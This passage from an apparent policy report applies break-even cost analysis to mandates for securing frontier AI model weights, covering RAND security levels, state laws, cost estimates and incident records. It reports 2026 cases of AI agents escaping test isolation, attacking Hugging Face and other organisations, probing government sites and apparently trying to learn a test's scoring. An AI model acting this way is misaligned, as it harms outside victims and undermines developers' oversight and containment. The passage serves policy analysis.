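This is useful evidence about wars, revolutions and economic crises, but it can't rule out a global collapse that none of those countries experienced. Nordhaus also applies the heavy tail to the level of consumption, while Weitzman applies it to the logarithm of consumption, a choice that makes extreme poverty far more likely. Data on past economic disasters don't show which approach is right for an unprecedented event.

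Weitzman had already answered the first version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that changing the preferences or cutting off the tail easily removes the infinity, but said the result then depends on how the analyst does it. A physical limit might not help either. Nordhaus used ice-core data to argue for an upper limit on warming, but Weitzman's response to such limits is that the harm from extreme warming would remain almost unbounded. Similarly, engineers can cap their estimate of a bomb's blast without capping the cost of a war that follows it.

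Nordhaus points out that if no measure can prevent the worst outcomes, they do not affect the choice between measures, however much they add to the expected loss. Officials who cite an enormous possible loss to support a mandate therefore need to show that the mandate would make that loss less likely.

### Several catastrophes at once

Break-even analysis normally treats one mandate at a time. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this can give the wrong answer when the measures are large relative to the economy. In the paper's example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each would halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. Welfare is minus the sum of 1/consumption in the two periods, which represents moderate risk aversion.

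| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

People would pay up to 40% of their consumption to avert either one of two catastrophes, so each measure is worthwhile on its own at a cost of 35%. But the best choice is to avert only one. Paying for the first measure leaves people poorer, and the second is then worth only 33% of what they have left, which is less than it costs. Together, the two measures are worth 60% of consumption, not 80%.

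A second catastrophe can also strengthen the case for averting the first. People would pay 33% to avert a catastrophe if it were the only one, but 40% if a second also threatened them, because they would expect to be poorer and would value what remains more highly. It is also not always right to deal with the worst danger first. Martin and Pindyck describe three catastrophes where the best policy is to avert the second and third and leave the first, even though the first, taken alone, offers by far the largest gain over its cost.

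The ordinary rule still holds for a few small projects. A mandate that costs $100 million a year makes no noticeable difference to national consumption, so officials can judge it separately. The result matters for measures that cost several per cent of national income, and for many small mandates that together cost that much.

### Fixed limits on acceptable risk

Some regulators avoid weighing costs against losses by setting a maximum acceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

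In this report's notation, a limit on incidents requires (1 − R)λ to stay below a set figure. If λ is 0.1 a year and the limit is 0.001, the mandate has to remove 99% of incidents, whatever it costs. The calculation uses neither C nor L, so it avoids the problem of an infinite average. It can also prevent officials from deciding that a risk is acceptable only after seeing how much it would cost to reduce.

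The method still needs an estimate of the remaining risk. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate below one in 10,000 a year would take 30,000 years without an event. Aviation engineers can test components and combine the results, but nobody can test attackers this way. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend that limits inform decisions about frontier AI but not determine them until the estimates improve.

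A probability limit that ignores the size of the loss can also be far too lenient. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examines claims that an American particle collider was safe. One group of physicists had calculated that the chance of it destroying the Earth in ten years was below two in 100 million. They called this limit safe and stringent, but it allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. Kent calculated that matching official policy on radiation would require a risk no higher than about 10^−15 a year, even if future generations were ignored.

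The 120 is an upper limit on expected deaths, not an estimate, and the physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think the disaster was impossible. Kent mainly objected that nobody had agreed on an acceptable risk beforehand. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, suggested that Compton had made up the number.

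### Precaution against the worst case

The precautionary principle requires less information than a fixed limit. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, describe it as a rule that governments should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty if delay may cause serious and irreversible harm. They argue that it obliges states to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction, even though experts disagree about how likely that is.

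The principle is a persuasive answer to officials who demand proof before doing anything, but it is less helpful for choosing between a $100 million mandate and a $10 billion one. Under a stricter version, officials choose whichever policy has the least bad worst outcome, regardless of probabilities. Since the worst outcome without a mandate is often a catastrophe, this version can justify almost any spending.

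Critics therefore object that a large enough imagined loss justifies any cost, and the same objection applies to break-even analysis. The invented mandate would break even if it halved a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of losing $200 quadrillion, more than a thousand years of world output. A supporter can propose a loss of that size, and an opponent can propose an equally unlikely disaster that the mandate might cause. Weitzman raises a similar problem when he asks how to compare the extreme risks of climate change with those of nuclear power or of deliberately altering the climate.

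The charge is strongest when analysts raise the loss without lowering its probability. With a Pareto exponent of 1.1, a loss ten times as large is about 12.6 times as rare, so each tenfold increase in size adds less to the expected loss than the one before. With an exponent of 0.7, it is only five times as rare, so each tenfold increase adds twice as much as the one before. In that case, imagined losses dominate the result unless there is a reason to cap them.

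Analysts can also ask what evidence suggests that a particular disaster could happen. Weitzman does this when he argues that climate change deserves more concern than asteroids or genetically modified crops. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids strike, and he puts the chance of a climate cataclysm in the next two centuries about 10,000 times higher. He also points out that countless natural mutations have not produced a plant that overran the rest, which makes him less worried about modified crops. He says his climate probabilities are very rough, but readers can at least dispute his reasons for them.

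### Waiting when decisions are irreversible

Officials who are unsure about a mandate can sometimes wait for better evidence. Waiting is more valuable when they cannot recover money already spent. Suppose a mandate requires a one-off outlay of $500 million. Tests a year from now will show whether it would prevent $1.4 billion of later losses or only $200 million, and officials consider the two equally likely.

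If officials act now, the average gain is $800 million − $500 million = $300 million, plus any losses the measures prevent in the first year. If they wait, they will spend the money only after a good result, so the average gain is half of $900 million, or $450 million. Waiting is therefore worth $150 million, and officials should wait unless the mandate would prevent more than $150 million in expected losses during the year.

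Irreversible harm is a reason to act sooner. A government can tighten port security after a small cargo theft, but it can't retrieve a secret that a thief has copied and passed on. The loss from an incident during the delay therefore has to include all the later damage that can't be undone. Weitzman makes this argument about carbon dioxide. About 35% of the carbon dioxide people emit is still in the atmosphere after a century, so governments that wait to see how bad the warming gets may find out too late. But spending can be irreversible too, so irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to act sooner. Weitzman accepts that large investments in clean energy could turn out to be partly unnecessary and impossible to recover.

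The main objection to delay is that officials may learn very little from it. After 20 years without an incident, a 21st lowers the upper limit on the annual incident rate only from 0.15 to 0.14. Engineering tests or trials at a few sites could teach them much more in the same time. The expected cost of delay also includes the small chance of a very large loss during the wait, which is easy to overlook because most years pass without a catastrophe.

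## Security duties, costs and incidents at frontier AI developers

A developer cannot take back model weights once a thief has copied them. A break-even calculation for protecting weights needs the same inputs as the earlier cases, but the public evidence is thinner. Researchers have a common scale for how well a developer protects its models, and several laws now mention weights. But hardly any cost figures are public, and protecting weights would have only partly prevented most known incidents.

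### What a thief gains

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains that weights are an attractive target because someone who has them can skip training the model. Training a leading model takes data, technical know-how and a great deal of computing power. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with the weights needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

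A company that hosts its own model can close an abusive customer's account or repair a weak safeguard for everyone at once, but it can do neither with a stolen copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that thieves could remove a model's safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. Arresting the original thief would not help much once those copies had spread.

Training has since become more expensive. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) gives estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a training programme in 2026 and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027.

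It is tempting to use these figures for L, but they measure something else. A developer still has its weights after a theft, so it doesn't have to repeat the training. It loses some of its lead over competitors, and other people suffer whatever harm the thief does with the model. Training cost says more about how much a thief would spend on stealing a model instead of building one. (A thief who can't buy enough chips might pay more.)

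The commercial loss from a stolen model probably shrinks fast. *Sovereign by necessity* points out that any fixed level of capability soon becomes cheap, and that a determined state can always build last year's model. The harm from misuse may last longer, because a criminal group might still be unable to train an equivalent model years after the theft.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It identified 38 ways to attack a developer's model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. RAND sorted attackers into five groups by ability and defined a matching security level (SL) for each.

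| Level | Attackers that a system at this level should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

The levels describe outcomes, and RAND adds sample sets of measures that should roughly achieve each one. An analyst cannot calculate R from these alone, because it also depends on how much of the loss each group of attackers causes. Suppose criminals and insiders account for 30% of the expected loss at a developer that has reached SL2, and states account for the other 70%. If moving to SL3 stopped four-fifths of the thefts by criminals and insiders but none by states, R would be only 24%.

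RAND recommends that developers urgently adopt several measures, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, letting fewer employees access the weights, watching for disloyal insiders and hiring outside experts to test security by attempting a theft. RAND thought developers could adopt most of the measures on its list within about a year. But in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop.

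Later work has extended this scale. The Institute for Security and Technology has set up a group to write a detailed standard for SL5, covering computer systems, buildings, insiders and suppliers, according to its *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In a follow-up report, RAND defines five "insight security levels" for the know-how behind AI models, which is harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents and employees' memories. This matters for R because a state that can no longer steal a model might steal the methods for making one.

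In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined how a government could make developers reach a given level of security. They studied seven security regimes in US industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that the regimes worked less well when any of four elements was weak: the lead organisation's ability, the clarity of requirements, compliance checks or penalties. They then compared four options for AI.

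| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Security conditions for selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and the ratings do not include prices. The researchers expect only the first option to aim to defend against state attackers across all high-risk developers. It would need a new act of Congress.

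### What developers already promise

A mandate's R and C include only what it adds to existing practice, and most large developers already have a policy on securing model weights. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed twelve company safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All of them covered weight security except the policy of Naver, a South Korean company.

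Developers' security promises differ in strength. Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to protect certain models against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list, which includes state programmes only if they use broad, untargeted techniques. This level of protection is close to SL3. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

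Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, objects in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He adds that OpenAI had made no concrete security commitments even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Google DeepMind has since updated its framework, so the first criticism may be out of date.

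### What the law requires

Three US states have passed frontier-model laws that mention weights, and the European Union has a code of practice. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Duty on weight security | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Publish a policy and follow it | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Publish a policy and follow it | 72 hours |
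| Illinois, SB 315 | Passed, with main duties due in 2028 | Publish a policy, follow it and pay for a yearly audit | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Open to companies that choose to sign | Adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework and a security goal | Varies with the incident |

None of the state laws sets a security level. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish, and comply with, a framework that includes its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". A developer that delivers SL2 may therefore break the law if it promised SL4, but not if it promised only SL2. It may also lower its standard if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

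The duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed that threshold, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The laws do not define "unreleased". A model that customers can use online but can't download presumably counts as unreleased, because its weights are still private.

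California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the duty covers. An earlier draft allowed $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

New York's law began differently and then moved towards California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the amended law keeps the clause on unreleased weights. The amended law also gives the state's financial regulator broad powers to make and enforce rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that this regulator has led on cybersecurity for almost a decade. The regulator might eventually require specific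 protections, although nobody has tested whether its powers allow this.

Illinois's law is the first in the country to require yearly independent compliance audits of frontier AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates the governor's signature, audits start in January 2028 and the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. The signed law still covers model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor compares a developer's practice with the developer's own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can still pass.

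The EU code comes closest to a fixed standard. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as going "beyond best practice" (quoted in METR 2025). They are also expected to name the attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. This goal roughly corresponds to SL3, but the code largely leaves the choice of measures to the company.

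An earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047 of 2024, would have required safety and security protocols before training began, as well as outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked for rules grounded in evidence.

### What higher security would cost

Published estimates are scarce, and the few that exist measure different things.

| Item | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Building government-owned SL5 data centres | "Tens of billions" of dollars (Nevo) |
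| RAND's urgent measures | About a year for most of them, no price |
| Measures against the most capable states | Perhaps five years to develop, no price |
| California's enforcement of SB 53 | $1.1 million in the first year, then $2 million a year |
| Developers' compliance with SB 53 | No official figure |
| Extra security staff at developers | No figure |
| Slower research | No measured figure |

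Nevo's figure is the only one on the scale of the problem. At a 3% discount rate over ten years, each $10 billion of construction costs about $1.2 billion a year. The figure seems to cover whole data centres, which developers would need anyway, so C should include only the extra cost of a secure building over an ordinary one. If a developer built a $30 billion secure facility instead of a $24 billion ordinary one, the mandate would add $6 billion, or about $700 million a year, before running costs.

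The official cost estimate for California, in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), covers only the state's own spending, including eight new posts at the Department of Justice, and leaves out developers' costs. The law's sponsors argued in the same document that its demands were minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily. If they are right, both C and R are very small. There also appears to be no official estimate of developers' costs under the New York and Illinois laws.

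Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that developers mainly fear delay from security measures, which may be a larger burden than the expense. He points out that if fewer employees can access the model weights, some will find it harder to contribute. Dividing information into compartments also means that fewer people look at each research problem. Some classic approaches to extreme security, such as requiring everyone to hold a security clearance, would be unworkable because so many people critical to these companies are not US citizens.

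He gives a hypothetical 50% slowdown as an example of something no company could accept, but he thinks most single measures would slow development far less. Even a 10% slowdown would put a developer about five weeks behind over a year. When he wrote, no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival.

The cost of slowing development to meet security requirements depends on who else has to comply. If one developer slows down alone, its customers may move to a competitor. Much of the revenue it loses is then a transfer to another company rather than a loss to society. Nevo calls the result a race to the bottom, in which companies avoid heavy security spending because their rivals might not match it. A mandate that covers every domestic developer removes most of that disadvantage. The remaining social costs are the delay of useful products and the possibility that foreign developers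 outside the mandate catch up.

Brundage is nevertheless optimistic about protecting model weights. A leading model takes up several terabytes, and almost nobody who uses it, including most researchers, needs direct access to the file. He therefore thinks a developer could lock the weights in something like a deep vault and let people work with the model through controlled channels. He compares the weights to the secret keys that protect internet commerce, which companies guard closely even though billions of people rely on them. His argument is plausible, but no developer has published a measurement of how much such a vault slows its research, and researchers who study a model's inner workings or change how it runs may need more access than he allows for.

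### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, two developers stopped some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' systems. These stoppages give indirect evidence on the cost of delay. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training that prepares its newest models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

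In September, OpenAI announced another pause, covering all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with outside tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company had also dropped a release planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

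There appears to be no public estimate of what any of these pauses cost. The two-week pause in August took up about 4% of a year, so it resembles a year-long 4% slowdown in one part of OpenAI's work. The comparison is rough because engineers can do other useful things during a short pause, while security rules would slow the same people every day.

The pauses show that a leading company can accept a delay of weeks even when its rivals keep working. OpenAI presumably expected to lose more by carrying on, given the risk of another incident and the reaction of customers and governments. That expected loss is a rough upper limit on the cost of the delay to OpenAI, but nobody has estimated either amount. The pauses provide little evidence about a slowdown that lasts for years.

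Better security could also save money by preventing some pauses. If a mandate delayed a developer by one week a year but prevented a two-week stoppage every second year, there would be no net delay.

### The public record of incidents

Reports of AI security incidents often mix four kinds of event: someone takes a model's weights, someone uses a hosted model without permission, a rival copies a model by training another on its answers, or a model enters outside systems during its own training or testing. The table separates these events and lists well-known cases, but it is not complete.

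| Date | Type | What happened | Source | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Weights taken | Meta's language model leaked online | RAND | No figure |
| January 2024 | Weights taken | A model from the French company Mistral leaked | RAND | No figure |
| January 2025 (disclosed) | Unauthorised access | A group used customers' stolen credentials to reach hosted models | Microsoft | No figure |
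| January 2025 | Copying through answers (suspected) | The Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its R1 model partly on answers from OpenAI's o1 | Brundage | No figure |
| From April 2026 | Model entered outside systems | Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | Anadolu Agency | No figure |
| July 2026 | Model entered outside systems | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | METR | No figure |
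| Summer 2026 | Model probed outside systems | OpenAI's agents probed US government sites | Associated Press | No figure |
| September 2026 | Model reached an outside system | An OpenAI agent in training got past a network restriction and queried another chatbot | Press Trust of India | No figure |

RAND counts the Meta case, and arguably the Mistral one, as irreversible leaks of some of the most capable models of their time. In both, the developer had already shared the weights with people outside the company, so the cases are good evidence that leaked weights spread but weak evidence about how often intruders break into a developer's own systems. The table may also omit thefts that developers never announced. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, notes that developers keep much of the information about their products private.

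The 2025 cases did not require stealing model weights. Microsoft announced its case in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* (2025). The DeepSeek case remains a suspicion, since Brundage had seen no conclusive proof. He also notes that R1 performed worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests, so any copying yielded less than stolen weights would have.

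The 2026 cases began inside the developers. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other people. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

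Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes them to tests, some as early as April, that staff had set up wrongly. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Later that month, the Associated Press described the OpenAI agents' approaches to government sites in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

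### Which incidents a weight-security mandate would affect

A mandate on weights would act most directly on theft. One of the measures RAND proposes shows how. A developer can physically limit the amount of data that leaves the machines that hold its weights. If a model takes up two terabytes and the limit is one gigabyte a day, a thief would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to send out the whole file. (A popular chatbot sends out more text than this, so developers would have to set limits separately for each channel.)

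The same limit would have done very little to protect Hugging Face. An agent needs to send only a few lines of text to attack a website, and a gigabyte holds perhaps hundreds of millions of words. Completely isolated networks, which RAND also recommends, would be more useful because they block small messages as well as large files. Whether a mandate reduces the risk of such break-ins therefore depends on which measures it requires. A rule that covered only theft might lead developers to choose data limits and leave test systems connected to the internet.

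A security mandate would partly cover unauthorised use of a hosted model. Better checks on employees' accounts would protect the weights and the company's internal tools, but would not stop a criminal who logs in with a paying customer's password.

Copying a model through its answers is the hardest to prevent, because the copier can look like any other customer. Brundage doubts that developers can block it without making their products less useful. Copying is also the obvious alternative for a rival who can no longer steal the weights. If every would-be thief switched to copying, a mandate would still have some value because the copy may be weaker than the original, but counting prevented thefts would overstate R.

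### How disclosure rules shape the count

The state laws will reveal very few thefts. Under all three, a theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign agency that copies a model and quietly uses it for research does not cause a reportable incident of that kind. A criminal who uses a stolen model only to steal money doesn't either, unless the damage reaches the laws' threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

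New York's original law was broader than California's, covering the compromise or release of weights that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this with California's wording. California's legislators had likewise narrowed some of their own categories to events that actually cause harm.

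The injury test also requires evidence that may never emerge. If a criminal group used a stolen model to plan an attack on a hospital, investigators would have to discover that the attackers used AI, identify the model and establish that the copy came from a theft. The developer's deadline runs from the discovery, which could come years after the theft.

Under the EU code, signatories should also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. EU officials could eventually compile a more useful count of incidents from these reports, but only for companies that have signed the code.

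The state definitions do not clearly cover break-ins by models. Loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts even without an injury if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless it occurs in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A developer could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills but had not asked the agents to attack an outside company.

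Even the reports that developers file will stay mostly private, because the laws exempt them from public records requests and officials will publish only anonymised summaries. California's summaries are due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

Until then, the public record will depend on who notices an incident. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. A theft of model weights has no such outside victim, so the developer may be the only one that could discover it. Brundage points out that a company might escape any financial or reputational damage if the public never finds out.

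## Would a frontier model security mandate break even?

The answer depends mostly on how much harm a stolen model would cause (L), which nobody has measured. Suppose, for illustration, that a mandate costs frontier developers a combined $1 billion a year (C) and halves the expected loss from stolen models (R = 50%). The break-even incident rate is then λ* = $1 billion / (0.5 × L).

| Average loss per incident (L) | Break-even rate (λ*) | Average interval | Chance of four years without an incident at that rate |
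|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2 a year | 6 months | 0.03% |
| $100 billion | 2% a year | 50 years | 92% |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% a year | 500 years | 99% |

### Comparison with legal thresholds

A loss of $1 billion matches the property damage threshold for a catastrophe in the state AI laws. If every incident caused exactly that much damage, breaking even would require two incidents a year. The laws' alternative threshold is 50 deaths, or $450 million at $9 million per death. At that loss per incident, breaking even would require more than four incidents a year.

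However, the $1 billion threshold is the smallest loss that counts, and the average could be far higher. If losses above $1 billion follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, they average $11 billion, and the mandate breaks even at one incident every five and a half years.

Some researchers prefer to set thresholds for expected annual damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses $1 billion a year as an example. That amount corresponds to λL, so a mandate costing $1 billion a year would have to remove the entire risk to break even. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that California's law counts property damage from a single incident, which is not comparable with a yearly total.

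### Using a published cost

Nevo's figure of "tens of billions" of dollars for SL5 data centres can replace the illustrative cost. A cost of $30 billion, spread over ten years at 3%, comes to about $3.5 billion a year. With R still at 50% and L at $100 billion, λ* rises from 2% to 7% a year, or one incident every 14 years. If only $6 billion of the construction cost pays for extra security, the yearly cost is about $700 million and λ* is 1.4%. Neither yearly cost includes running costs or the effect of slower research.

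Uncertainty about construction costs therefore changes λ* by a factor of five, while uncertainty about L, which could be $1 billion or $1 trillion, changes it by a factor of a thousand.

### What four years of evidence can rule out

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. If nobody has used stolen weights to cause a catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the rate of such catastrophes could still be as high as 3/4, or 0.75 a year, by the rule of three.

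Four years without a catastrophe rule out a rate of two a year, so on these assumptions the mandate would not pay for itself if each catastrophe cost only $1 billion. This record provides almost no evidence about the larger losses, because four such years are very likely whether the annual probability is 2% or 0.2%.

The limit of 0.75 also assumes the danger has been constant. Early models may have been too weak to help anyone cause $1 billion of damage. If so, the years when they were the best available provide no evidence about stronger ones. If only the past year's models are dangerous enough, the limit is three catastrophes a year, and the record can't rule out any of the rates in the table.

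### Matching the rate to the loss

Carpenter and colleagues use a standard insurance model in which incidents arrive at random and each causes its own loss. The average total loss per year is λL, provided that λ counts the same incidents whose losses L averages. If analysts raise λ by counting more incidents, such as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, they also need to include the losses from those incidents in L.

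Suppose catastrophic thefts occur at a rate of 2% a year and cost $100 billion each, so the expected loss is $2 billion a year. If an analyst adds ten minor incidents a year that cost $5 million each, λ rises to 10.02 and L falls to about $205 million. The expected loss rises slightly, to $2.05 billion, and R* falls from 50% to 49%. But if the analyst raises λ and leaves L at $100 billion, the expected loss becomes $1 trillion and R* falls to 0.1%, which makes almost any mandate look worthwhile.

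Adding incidents with a different cause also changes R. Suppose break-ins by agents cost another $2 billion a year and a mandate on weights prevents none of them. Including them doubles the expected loss and halves R* to 25%. But a mandate that halves losses from theft now removes only a quarter of the total loss, so R is also 25% and the mandate still just breaks even.

Frequent small attacks may add up to little damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) works through a case in which ten criminal groups each launch 200 ransomware attacks a year. About 6.4% succeed and cost $0.8 million each, so the 128 successful attacks cause $102 million of damage a year. Even if stolen models caused all of that damage, a mandate that halved it would save only about a twentieth of the mandate's $1 billion cost.

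### From a stolen model to large-scale harm

Several things have to happen before a theft causes a catastrophe. The thief needs enough computing power to run the model. Either the thief must have harmful aims or the copy must spread to someone who does. The model must help that person do something other tools would not, and the attack must then succeed.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the later steps for one kind of attack, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people able to make such a virus by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic, and the likely number of deaths.

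Righetti then supposes that AI enables another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. Without further safeguards, the number of capable people rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion. The 90% range for expected deaths with AI is very wide, from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) reviewed the work, and their median estimates imply an increase of about 6,000 deaths.

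*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities. The increase implies at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year, a loss of about $11 billion if each death is valued at $9 million.

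These estimates cover harm from capable AI however people obtain it, so theft would cause only part of that harm. A $1 billion mandate that prevents half of the loss from stolen models breaks even if that loss is at least $2 billion a year. The last column shows this $2 billion as a share of the added harm.

| Source | Added expected loss a year | Share that must come from stolen models |
|---|---|---|
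| Righetti | $100 billion | 2% |
| Righetti's reviewers | $50 billion | 4% |
| Expert survey, minimum | $11 billion | 19% |

The estimates behind the 2% share are weak, though it may look easy to reach. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical threshold for biological risk and concluded that the evidence was too thin. Later results also give some reason for caution. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of outbreak risk after seeing the results of a 2025 trial of whether AI improves people's laboratory skills. They thought the risk would only double even if a future trial showed a fivefold improvement.

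For cybercrime, the answer depends on the estimate of total losses. Anterola and colleagues cite a global estimate of $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024. If a stolen model raised cybercrime by 1% for a year, L would be $5 billion on the global figure, and the mandate would break even at one theft every two and a half years. On the FBI's figure, L would be $166 million, and the mandate would break even at 12 thefts a year. The global figure includes spending on defence, while the FBI's excludes unreported losses.

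Analysts also have to subtract the harm that people could do with the model without stealing it. To estimate this, analysts could adapt the exposure factor that Anterola and colleagues use to compare AI harm under different kinds of release. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use online, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for open weights. A stolen copy that spreads widely is much like an open release. Suppose a model would cause $20 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it online. If the factor is 0.3 while only trusted customers have access and 1.5 once a stolen copy spreads, the theft adds 1.2 × $20 billion, or $24 billion a year. These factors are invented, and Anterola and colleagues call theirs illustrative too.

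No one appears to have published a monetary estimate of what a country would lose if a rival state stole its best AI model. A $1 trillion loss is therefore easier to illustrate with an epidemic, where about 110,000 deaths, valued at $9 million each, would add up to that amount.

### If open models soon catch up

A theft adds little harm if anyone can soon download an equally capable model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By July 2025, the paper described open models as catching up within a few months, although Meta's Llama 4 had fallen short of expectations. The gap can change with each major release.

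Righetti's $100 billion is a yearly figure, so the loss from a theft depends on how long the stolen model stays ahead. The table multiplies the $100 billion by the length of the lead and by the chance that the copy spreads to people who would misuse it. It assumes that the developer's own safeguards would have prevented the harm if the model had not been stolen.

| Lead over open models | L if the copy certainly spreads | λ* | L if the chance of spread is 10% | λ* |
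|---|---|---|---|---|
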